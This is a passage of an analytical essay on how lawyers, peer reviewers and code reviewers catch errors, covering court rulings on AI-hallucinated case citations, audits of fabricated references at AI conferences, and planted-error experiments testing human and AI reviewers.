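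In *Dec v. Mullin* in March 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago considered whether lawyers should check the cases their opponents cite. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) recounts that a lawyer had copied two non-existent cases and a false quotation from another brief. They were in the section on the standard of review, which sets out how closely an appeal court should examine the decision below. Nobody disputed that standard, so the opposing lawyers had nothing to gain by looking up the cases. The judges still wrote that their failure to do so "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree", but did not impose a duty to check. In June another case before the same court, *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, involved a brief in which roughly half the cases were non-existent or falsely labelled as that court's own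 decisions. UIC Law Library reports that the judges asked the government's lawyer at the hearing whether the government should have noticed.

These judges have a practical case for making opponents check. Garcia Marmolejo pointed out that her court has one of the busiest dockets in the country and little time to search for fakes. The opposing lawyer has to answer the argument anyway. April Dawson, a law school dean quoted in ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*, says that reading the cases behind it is part of that job. This is convincing when the argument depends on those cases, but in a dispute like *Dec*, the client would be paying for a check that helps only the court. An opponent's check also wouldn't always save the judge much work. Miller had to read the main cases in *Nuvola* to decide whether she agreed with the parties about them,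 though an earlier warning would have let her deal with the fakes at the hearing.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that it was "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. He is right about Rule 11, which holds lawyers responsible for what they themselves submit to the court. UIC Law Library also notes that lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about but need not investigate every filing by the other side. But the judges in *Elizondo*, *Nuvola* and *Dec* did not fine anyone for missing an opponent's fakes. Refusing to award fees is a milder step, and Wilkinson accepts that a court may deny a lawyer's request if it is disappointed by her diligence. His objection would not help Torres's lawyer in the pet custody case, who also submitted the fakes to the court by copying them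 into a proposed order.

Under the present rules, a lawyer has to report misconduct she knows about but does not have to look for it, so the easiest way to avoid an unpleasant report is not to read the cases. A duty to check would close this gap, but it could also encourage careless filers to leave the work to their opponents, as Feldman tried to do when he asked MacMull to check his replacement brief. The amount of work would also depend on the scope of the duty. Confirming that the main cases exist takes little time, but in the New York appeal before Judge LaSalle, his colleague Valerie Brathwaite Nelson told the lawyers that they should have noticed the misrepresented holdings too. To find those, a lawyer might have to read every case in the brief.

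### Reasons not to look, or to stay silent

A self-represented opponent may have no access to a commercial database. Feldman complained to Failla about the "walled garden" of Westlaw and Lexis. Failla called this a red herring, because others in the case had already correctly cited the published decision he should have cited, and he had admitted that he could get access to both databases. The excuse would be stronger coming from someone representing herself. She also generally has no lawyer's fees to recover, because she has not paid a lawyer.

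The value of the dispute also matters. In *Williams v. Honl*, responding to the faulty brief and to the court's later order cost just over $8,000 in fees. In a case worth less than that, a client may reasonably tell her lawyer to answer the argument without checking the citations. She could ask to be reimbursed, but only after paying the fees herself.

When several parties face the same brief, each can leave the checking to the others. In the New York appeal, neither the city's lawyer nor the landowner's lawyer reported the fakes. The city's lawyer told the judges that she had concentrated on the part of the brief that concerned her client. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, which Barago describes, two defendants reported non-existent cases, and a third asked for fees only after the court had taken up the matter. The judge refused to award the third defendant fees, partly because that defendant's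 own reply had not mentioned the fakes.

A lawyer may also notice a fake and say nothing. The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that she may not want to seem to be piling on, particularly if she thinks she has already refuted the argument. She may also prefer to leave a weak brief as it is, because reporting the error can give the filer a chance to repair it. The court in *Williams v. Honl* allowed an amended version, on conditions, and Rule 11's 21-day period gives filers a similar chance. Since *Noland*, she risks losing her fees if she stays silent, but that will not worry her much if she never expected to recover them.

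### Have the penalties deterred anyone?

In April 2025 a New York federal judge said sanctions were usually between $1,500 and $5,000, according to Bloomberg Government. The fees and fine in *Couvrette* totalled about 22 times the top of that range. Meanwhile, UIC Law Library counted 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026, about 2.4 times the 2025 rate. The blog post *Federal judge imposes what may be the most expensive sanction for hallucinations* (2026) gave a running total of 768 cases in March and 901 on 19 April.

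Charlotin's worldwide count then fell from quarter to quarter. The large awards of the winter may have frightened lawyers into checking their work, but his own explanation, that the AI models and tools improved, fits the timing too. Larger fee awards also give opponents more reason to report what they find, which makes the count harder to interpret.

Delays also make the records harder to interpret. In November 2026, a Delaware judge sanctioned two lawyers over a brief from the previous year, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Dollar totals are no more reliable. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, counted at least $145,000 in US sanctions for the first quarter of 2026, while UIC Law Library found more than $225,000 in fees in just four cases. ComplexDiscovery's figure for February was $250, though Affable lost its entire case that month.

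Some lawyers were not deterred. Feldman kept citing false authorities after direct warnings from the judge. In *Billups*, a junior lawyer had attended a course on the ethics of using AI, and her firm adopted a stricter policy after the first faulty filing came to light. The court later learned that she had broken the policy and drafted at least ten filings with hallucinations. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. But these lawyers were caught, and the records would not show a lawyer who read about *Couvrette* and then checked her citations. Finding out how many lawyers did so would require checking every citation in random samples of briefs from before and after the large awards.

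## Audits of published papers: what peer review let through

Researchers have run this kind of search on scientific papers. Papers list their references in a fairly standard form, and databases such as Google Scholar and Crossref index most of the works that scientists cite, so software can look up millions of references and leave people to check the suspicious ones. When a published paper contains a fabricated reference, several reviewers have usually missed it, although authors sometimes add references to the final version after review.

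### NeurIPS 2025

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do. NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious, accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 papers submitted in 2025. At least three reviewers read each paper, and the organisers had told them to flag hallucinations.

*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* describes a scan of 4,841 of the accepted papers by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues at GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and checking citations. Its tool searches the web and academic databases for each reference and flags any it cannot find, and a staff member then checks those. The team counted a reference as hallucinated if it contained errors that language models often make and people rarely do, such as invented authors or a title blended from two real papers. They did not count misspellings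 or dead links.

They listed 100 such references. Their report gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies all 100 references and uses the figure of 53 papers, about 1.1 per cent of those scanned.

Ansari judged 66 of the references to be completely invented and 27 to be mixtures of real and false details. At least 29 carried another paper's identifier, so a reviewer who clicked the link would have found a real paper and might have looked no further. But some of the fakes were obvious without a search. One paper cited two works by "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another cited John Doe and Jane Smith. A third contained 13 fabricated references, several with identifiers that ended in a row of Xs. If these were in the versions under review, the most likely explanation is that nobody read the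 reference lists closely.

GPTZero used the report to advertise its citation checker, and a striking number helps sell the product. This gives it something like the motive of an opposing party, which none of the reviewers had. It also published every reference on its list, so anyone can check its claims. One team whose paper was listed replied that a mistake had occurred when they generated the reference, and supplied the real work they had meant to cite.

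### Why the estimates differ

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, reported a much higher rate. They built a program, RefChecker, and ran it on accepted papers from the AI conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML and the computer security conference USENIX Security. In 2025, roughly one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers contained at least two references that were probably hallucinated. GPTZero's figure is less than a quarter of that, even though it also counted papers with only one such reference, which should have made its figure higher.

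Different definitions may explain part of the gap. RefChecker counts a reference if the work does not exist or the author list is substantially wrong, and ignores errors in the year or venue. GPTZero also counts false authors, but only when the mistake looks AI-generated. A person who carelessly copies a list of names could therefore add to RefChecker's total but not to GPTZero's. The amount of human checking probably matters too. GPTZero's staff confirmed each listed reference by hand, whereas RefChecker settles doubtful cases with a further web search. Russinovich and colleagues call RefChecker's results "likely" hallucinations.

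The figure of 1.1 per cent is best read as a minimum, perhaps mainly because GPTZero did not list everything it found. Its staff wrote that they had discovered "100s" of hallucinated citations, but they published exactly 100.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared only titles, a narrower test that a real title with invented authors would pass. They found invalid references in 1.5 per cent of NeurIPS papers from 2020 to 2025. Across eight AI and security conferences, the yearly rate stayed between 0.76 and 0.98 per cent until 2024, then rose to 1.61 per cent in 2025. The earliest of those papers predate ChatGPT, so AI did not cause some of the errors these audits find. One wrong title, for a paper on a method called AugMix, appeared in 16 papers. Xu and colleagues traced it to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website many conferences use for peer review.

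Audits that rely on software alone can mistake many real references for fake ones. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 references, but 1,301 were real works and another 490 were websites and other non-academic sources. Sixteen people needed about a month to sort them. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) describes a similar search of AI survey papers, in which 939 of 5,514 citations had no match. Only 5.1 per cent of the 939 seemed to be untraceable, so an unchecked count would have been about 20 times too high. In most of the other cases, the software had misread the text.

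The largest hand-checked audit in a single field covers computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) started with all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences, including their workshops. They checked only references that mentioned one of these conferences or the preprint server arXiv, and flagged titles without a close match in the databases. This left 2,950 papers to examine by hand. They counted a reference as real when they were unsure, and stopped checking a paper once they found one fake.

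The audit found fabricated references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six meetings audited, accounted for 154 of them. A single flagged reference was weak evidence of fabrication, since only about 5 per cent of papers with one flag contained a fake, compared with 77 per cent of papers with four or more.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) did a similar audit of computing education research in *Testing Our Foundations*, posted in September 2026 ahead of a conference the following February. They obtained records of everything in the digital library of the ACM, the main professional society for computing, examined 113,588 references from education papers published since 2021, and searched by hand for 464 doubtful works. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid record and it contained demonstrably false details.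 At the field's Technical Symposium, such references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. In 229 of 828 suspicious records, the published paper was correct and the error was in the library's own data.

| Audit | Papers | What counted | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Errors typical of AI, confirmed by staff | 1.1%, with at least one |
| Xu and colleagues | NeurIPS 2020–2025 | Untraceable or seriously wrong title, confirmed by hand | 1.5%, with at least one |
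| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | No such work, or substantially wrong authors | About 5%, with at least two |
| Sakai and colleagues | EMNLP 2025 | No such work, or at least two key details wrong, confirmed by hand | 3.7%, with at least one |
| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2026 | No valid record and demonstrably false details, confirmed by hand | 2.3%, with at least one |

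Sakai and colleagues checked only some of the references and confirmed every case by hand, yet still found fake references in 3.7 per cent of papers at EMNLP, so a figure of several per cent for NeurIPS is plausible. None of these percentages is a detection rate, because the audits did not count the fakes that reviewers caught.

### Catches and misses at the same conference

Reviewers for ACL 2026 identified many non-existent references, according to the organisers, who rejected the submissions containing them. The organisers then ran an automated check on the final versions of the accepted papers, and senior members of the programme committee examined every flagged reference. More than 100 papers that had passed peer review cited literature that did not exist. The organisers rejected these too, although they knew that some authors might already have booked their travel. The association's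 executive later decided that these papers had to go through the normal resubmission process.

Reviewers can evidently catch fabricated references, but the statement does not give the number they caught. If they caught 100 affected submissions and missed at least 100 more that were accepted, the detection rate would be no higher than 50 per cent. It could be far lower, because the final check did not cover submissions rejected for other reasons. If a quarter of the affected papers that reviewers missed were accepted, the 100 known misses would imply 400 in all, and the detection rate would be 20 per cent. To calculate the real rate, someone would have to run the same check on every submission as reviewers first saw it. That would also show which fakes authors added after the review.

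*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the reference lists of 2,241 biology preprints (papers posted online before a journal publishes them) with those of the published versions. All of the preprints contained references that the researchers could not match to a real work. They estimate that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions.

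Authors or copy editors may have removed some of the references in the other 14.7 per cent without prompting from a reviewer, so reviewers did not necessarily catch them all. The sample also contains only published papers, so it leaves out those that were rejected because an editor or reviewer noticed a fake reference.

When journals catch fake references, it may mostly be in papers they reject. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), the political scientist Alison Johnston, who co-edits a journal, says she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She finds them with plagiarism software and then checks them herself. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a reference checker, told Naddaf and Quill that it flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. Naddaf and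 Quill take this as a sign that publishers catch a large proportion. Some of the drop must come from journals rejecting poor papers for other reasons without noticing the fakes. Still, Shockman's observation fits Zhao and colleagues' result if journals reject many papers with fake references but seldom clean up the ones they accept. Johnston's method also shows that an editor with software may catch the fakes before any reviewer sees the paper.

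### Why reviewers seldom look

ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about 4.2 per reviewer. The conference papers that Xu and colleagues studied had an average of 39 references, so a reviewer with 4.2 such papers would have about 164 references to look up. At two minutes each, that would take nearly five and a half hours, in addition to the time needed to assess the experiments.

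Because a paper's reviewers would all be looking up the same references, each can reasonably hope that another will do it, as the lawyers did when several parties faced one faulty brief. Most researchers don't see checking references as the reviewer's job anyway. Of 94 researchers who answered Xu and colleagues' survey, 91.5 per cent said that authors bear the main responsibility for accurate citations, and only 3.2 per cent named reviewers. Among the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7 per cent did not check references thoroughly and 80 per cent had never suspected a fake reference. This group is small, and because people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, the true figures may be worse.

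Reviewers are unpaid and anonymous to the authors. Anonymity lets them criticise freely. When someone leaked the names of many ICLR 2026 reviewers, the organisers received reports of threats and harassment, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. But anonymity also means that a reviewer's reputation doesn't depend on whether she catches problems. Most penalties for reviewers concern other things. Sakai and colleagues point out that a reviewer who is late may have her own submissions rejected, which encourages her to finish quickly. They add that conferences have lowered the qualifications for reviewers as submissions have grown, and that many reviewers now assess papers on unfamiliar topics, where a made-up title looks as plausible as a real one.

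Software can do the first search cheaply. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one conference-wide scan at about four cents a paper, which would come to less than $800 for all the submissions to ICLR 2026. Confirming the results takes more work. Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in ICLR submissions and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to check. ICLR's organisers found that automated checking raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. The organisers therefore had at least three people look at a flagged paper before rejecting it, and authors could appeal. This division of labour is sensible because it leaves reviewers free to judge the science, but it means that finding fake references is no longer part of peer review in the usual sense.

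### How much a fabricated reference matters

The NeurIPS board played down what GPTZero's report implied about the research. In a statement quoted in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026), the board said that even if 1.1 per cent of papers had incorrect references because of AI, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a chatbot a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference.

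In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica objected that this amounts to tolerating invented evidence. She argued that authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so a conference should treat a made-up reference as seriously as a made-up experimental result. She wanted NeurIPS to make clear that it would not accept such references in future, because otherwise authors would keep taking the risk. She did not much mind whether it had the 2025 papers corrected or retracted.

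The board's innocent explanation is possible. Jessica herself describes a friend who asked a language model to tidy up a list of correct citations just before a deadline. It added a paper that did not exist, with the friend as one of its authors. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from an automatic alert that a dentistry paper had cited a garbled version of one of his preprints. A co-author of the dentistry paper blamed a ChatGPT suggestion accidentally included during drafting, and the journal corrected the reference. But the board's example fits the 27 partly false references on GPTZero's list better than the 66 that Ansari judged complete inventions, because a chatbot working from a description of a real paper would normally keep some of the details.

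Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. One in 2,828 papers from 2023 cited a non-existent work, compared with one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of leading medical journals, want journals to retract every such paper, partly to make other authors check their references. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, as in one paper where 18 of 30 references seemed to be fake. He thinks a correction is enough for a paper with one or two incidental fakes, which describes 91 per cent of those his group found. When the group checked in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 per cent of the affected papers.

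Topaz's rule seems right for deciding whether a paper's findings still stand. A proof does not become false because the introduction cites an imaginary paper. A fake reference does more harm in a review article, which summarises earlier research, because the references are much closer to being the data and a fake one can undermine the conclusion directly. The fabrication rate was also 57 per cent higher in review articles than in other papers.

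Jessica's argument is stronger as a point about whoever produced the paper. Someone who cites a non-existent work has not read it, and probably did not check the final list either, which gives a reviewer reason to distrust the parts of the paper she cannot check. Some evidence supports this distrust. Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of hallucinated references was 4.5 times as high in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, even though the moderators do not systematically check references. Chris Graf, who is responsible for research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, told Naddaf and Quill that such references more often than not reflect wider problems with a paper.

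The blog post *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* raises a more radical objection. It argues that authors include dozens of unnecessary references to make a paper look scientific, and that making sure they all exist only improves the appearance. If so, reviewers who skip the reference list may be making a reasonable choice about where to spend their time.

### Errors that a reference check cannot find

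A reference audit checks whether a cited work exists, but not whether it supports the claim. Zhao and colleagues think that real works cited for things they do not contain are more common than invented ones, and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist quoted by Retraction Watch, calls fabricated references "low-hanging fruit" and considers inaccurate or biased citation the bigger problem. Court records are likewise skewed towards the errors that are easiest to prove.

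These audits provide even less information about methods and results. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* notes that GPTZero focused on citations and left open whether the papers contained invented facts. A paper can have accurate references and a useless experiment, or the reverse. Reviewers who never look at references may be good at spotting a missing control group or a gap in a proof, since conferences mainly ask them to do that, or they may be poor at it. The count of fake references would be the same either way.

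Cheap reference checkers will probably make the audits even less informative. An author who runs one before submitting can remove every fake reference without reading any of the remaining works. The published record would look cleaner even if the author took no more care over the analysis. Researchers have had to plant faulty methods and unsupported conclusions in manuscripts to find out how often reviewers notice them.

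## Experiments with planted errors: how much reviewers find

The largest of these experiments took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and used human-written papers. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) gave 607 of the journal's reviewers up to three papers each. All three were published reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper.

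Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29 per cent, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. In all three papers, the error they noticed most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to its groups, which anyone who reviews clinical trials learns to look for. They were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context. The number of errors found also varied a good deal between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper.

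The trial mainly tested whether training helps, and Schroter and colleagues had already published that result in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a day-long workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a third got no training. On the second paper, the self-taught group found 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, against 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third paper, about six months later, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback with 616 reviewers, found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports.

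Ordinary reviewers may do somewhat worse than these averages. Of the 1,256 reviewers the researchers considered, only 609 were eligible and agreed to take part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (an average of 2.11 against 2.67).

Two smaller experiments from the 1990s gave similar results. In one, summarised in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on a median of two, and nobody noticed more than five. One group, who did not know they were in a study, did no better or worse than the others, which is some evidence that reviewers behave much the same in an experiment as at work.

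William Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious report of a migraine treatment for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 reviewers who returned reports found about a third of the major errors, and 68 per cent did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. According to KevinMD (2013), a physicians' blog, the minor errors included fabricated references. If so, Baxt's team was testing reviewers on fake citations 25 years before *Mata*. Even reviewers who rejected the paper found only about a quarter of the minor errors.

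### Reviewers who stop early

One of Godlee's reviewers later objected to how the researchers had counted the errors reviewers found. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary health care at Oxford, wrote to *Times Higher Education* that she had not known the paper was part of an experiment. She had told the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. She thought many reviewers would have done the same and gone back to their day jobs.

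Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may have stopped once they had enough to condemn a paper, so the averages may understate what those reviewers could have found. But this cannot explain why reviewers who recommended publication missed errors, since they had no obvious reason to keep quiet about a fatal flaw they had seen. These reviewers also missed the most. In Baxt's experiment, the reviewers who recommended rejection found 39 per cent of the major errors, those who wanted a revision found 30 per cent, and the 15 who would have accepted the paper found 17 per cent. At the *BMJ*, over 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the others.

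Greenhalgh's objection is stronger if the reviewer's job is to keep bad papers out of the journal, because finding one fatal flaw is enough to reject a paper. Of the untrained reviewers at the *BMJ*, 76 per cent recommended rejecting the second paper, although they had found fewer than a quarter of its major errors on average. But all these papers were exceptionally bad. A reviewer with a 29 per cent chance of noticing any given error will probably notice at least one out of nine, but if the paper contains only one serious error, she will usually miss it.

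The reviewer's verdict is also less useful when the author can revise the work with little effort. If a reviewer names three of nine errors and the author uses AI to fix those three overnight, the new version still contains six errors, but the reviewer's best reasons for rejecting it are gone.

### Whether reviewers like the result

Emerson and colleagues (2010) tested whether a paper's findings affect how many errors reviewers notice. They wrote two versions of a report on a fictitious trial, which compared a single dose of antibiotics before surgery with a dose followed by another 24 hours of treatment. In one version the longer treatment worked better, and in the other it made no difference. Both versions had identical methods sections and the same five errors. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the reviewers for two orthopaedic journals knew that a test manuscript might arrive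 during the year, but not which manuscript it would be.

The researchers received 210 reviews. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the version that reported no effect and 0.41 in the positive version. They recommended publishing the no-effect version 80 per cent of the time and the positive version 97.3 per cent of the time.

None of these reviewers stood to gain from finding an error in either version, so the difference must come from how they reacted to the result. They may have preferred the positive finding and read it less critically. Or the lack of an effect may have sent them back to the methods for an explanation, since a badly run trial can miss a real benefit. In both cases, they found more errors when they had a reason to doubt the conclusion, which an opposing lawyer has whenever she reads a brief against her client.

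The experiment gives only limited support to the idea that a stronger motive makes a good checker. The detection rate doubled, but only from 8 to 17 per cent, so the more critical reviewers still missed more than four in five errors. They also gave the methods section a lower score, 7.53 against 8.24, although the text was identical. The extra errors they noticed may explain some of the difference. Reviewers who dislike a result may also mark down sound work along with the mistakes, which would make them less useful to an editor.

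Michael Mahoney reported a related bias in *Publication Prejudices* in 1977. His reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical views. According to Discover, an experiment at a 2015 conference found a weaker preference for positive results than most earlier studies had, perhaps because the attendees were unusually aware of the problem. Emerson's experiment remains the more direct evidence of how many errors such reviewers catch, since neither of these results shows that.

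Putting a reviewer's name on her report seems to have less effect. Godlee and colleagues asked some reviewers to sign and others to stay anonymous, and also hid the authors' names from some of them. Neither change significantly affected the number of weaknesses reviewers noticed. A reviewer who signs has little to lose by missing a weakness, because the authors are unlikely to complain about that. Penalizing missed errors or rewarding found ones might work better, but these experiments did not test either.

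### Adding more reviewers

Journals usually ask two or three people to review a paper, so a low detection rate for one reviewer might not matter much. If each reviewer independently has a probability *p* of finding any given error, *k* reviewers together find a share 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of the errors. Reviewers for the *BMJ* found an average of 2.58 errors out of nine, so *p* is 0.287, and three reviewers would find 1 − 0.713³, or 64 per cent.

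This assumes that all the errors are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 57 per cent chance of noticing each one in half of the errors, and that nobody notices the other half. A single reviewer still finds 29 per cent on average, but three reviewers together find only 46 per cent, and no number of reviewers can find more than half.

| Reviewers | All errors equally findable | Half findable, half never found |
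|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 41% |
| 3 | 64% | 46% |
| 6 | 87% | 50% |

Differences in how hard errors are to find always lower the share that three reviewers find together, because the second and third spend much of their effort finding what the first has already found. Differences between reviewers don't have this effect. If an editor picks three reviewers at random, the expected share of errors they find together depends only on the average reviewer, even though some are careful and some careless.

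Some errors in a real paper can be much easier to find than others. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 readers to examine the tables and figures of a published stem cell trial for statements that could not both be true. The researchers already knew of 37 discrepancies in the paper, none of them planted, and the readers found two more. The average reader found 4.7 per cent of the 39, and 62 per cent of readers found none.

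Some of the 39 errors were much easier to find than others. Of the 260 readers, 18 per cent noticed the easiest, a difference between the two patient groups at the start of the trial, but nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a negative score on a scale of heart failure, which is impossible. If all the errors had been equally easy to find, the readers would almost certainly have found every one between them. The readers were less expert than typical peer reviewers, since half were medical students, and those who reported their time spent a median of 20 minutes. That may explain why they found few errors on average, but not why they found some errors so much more often than others.

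Real reviews offer another rough check on the figure for a single reviewer. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, broke the published reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals into separate criticisms. A second human reviewer raised 25.8 per cent of the points the first had raised. That share would equal the second reviewer's detection rate if the two worked independently and all the problems were equally visible. It is close to the *BMJ*'s 29 per cent, but this may be partly luck. Reviewers tend to notice the same obvious problems, which raises the overlap, but many of their criticisms are suggestions or matters of taste, which lowers it.

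### Planted errors and AI reviewers

Litvak (2026) ran the same kind of test on AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting important passages. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, so seven errors escaped all of them. If the systems had worked independently and the errors had been equally hard, the chance of every system missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500, based on their individual scores, and even one such miss would have been surprising.

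All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements about pre-registration (filing a public plan before the study starts) and about whether the authors had reported every measure they took. Without these statements, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about this, but he did not give the papers to human reviewers.

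The AI's 71 per cent is not directly comparable with the *BMJ*'s 29 per cent, because the errors and the fields were different. Litvak had also discarded a first set of errors because AI models found it too easy. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 each, while the human reviews that Kim and colleagues studied averaged 8.8 criticisms, so it had far more chances to find a planted error. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were right.

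Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, did measure false alarms. They planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent astrophysics and machine learning preprints, and also gave the AI reviewers clean copies. The best total detection rates were 70.6 per cent in astrophysics, for the researchers' own system, Skepthical, and 81.1 per cent in machine learning, for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions. Most systems had false alarm rates below 10 per cent.

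The citation errors in this experiment misdescribed real papers, for example by misquoting a value or reversing a conclusion. In astrophysics, Skepthical, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers, caught 46.7 per cent of them, and no other system caught more than 26.7 per cent. The same systems were much better at finding numerical mistakes, which a reviewer can often spot by comparing two parts of the same paper. In machine learning, several systems caught more than half of the citation errors without having to retrieve anything, apparently because the models had already learned more of that literature.

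### Manuscripts written by AI

Nobody seems to have planted errors in AI-written manuscripts and counted how many of them human reviewers found. The closest experiment is in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes The AI Scientist, a system that produces a complete paper, from the idea and the experiments to the text. With the organisers' permission, the researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the ICLR 2025 conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they were judging came from AI, but not which ones.

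One of the three papers got scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, so the standard was not high, and the researchers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. They list common faults in the system's work, including experiments that do not correctly implement the idea and inaccurate citations. But we cannot tell from the reviewers' scores what share of the faults in these three papers they noticed.

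Reviewers may catch fewer errors in AI-generated work than the *BMJ* results suggest, because Schroter and colleagues put their errors in the text, where a careful reader could find them. When AI runs the experiment as well as writing it up, the mistake may be in the code or the data. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises a test by Beel and colleagues in which five of 12 AI-run experiments failed in execution, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. It also cites an audit by Luo and colleagues of papers from systems with hidden flaws in their methods. Auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7 per cent of the time, on a balanced set where guessing would give about 50 per cent. Accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent when auditors had the records of how the system had done the work.

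A journal could therefore ask for those records, which an AI system can save automatically at every step. But reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent just under two hours on a paper, and few would have time to read a long log of code and failed runs as well.

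## Code review: experiments and project data

Code reviewers can read the work itself, whereas peer reviewers usually read only a description of it. A pull request shows the lines added and removed, the author's explanation of the change's purpose and, in most projects, the results of automated tests.

### What a reviewer can see

Some faults are visible in the changed lines alone, such as a comparison written the wrong way round or a password copied into a log file. Others depend on code that the change leaves untouched. A new function may duplicate one the project already has, or an edit may break another part of the program that relied on the old behaviour. The reviewer can open other files, but she has to know the project well enough to guess which ones matter.

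Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers of pull requests by coding agents point to code outside the change. Coding agents are AI systems that take a task, edit the code and submit the change themselves. Of 92,042 review comments in 2,034 projects, 6.5 per cent named an existing function, file or other item outside the change. In one example, an agent had edited some documentation, and the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to a different function defined in a file the agent had not touched. The share of comments that draw on the rest of the code is probably higher, because Farrag's program misses many references and reviewers can think about other code without naming it.

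Farrag cites research on industrial and student reviews in which most of the defects reviewers found made the code harder to understand or change but did not affect the program's visible behavior. Comments on these defects help whoever maintains the code, but they make the number of review comments a poor measure of how many bugs were caught.

### Experiments with known vulnerabilities

Researchers have measured how often reviewers detect security vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. In one experiment, from the Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities*, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and the developers' overall effectiveness was low. Developers with more experience or education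 did no better than the rest.

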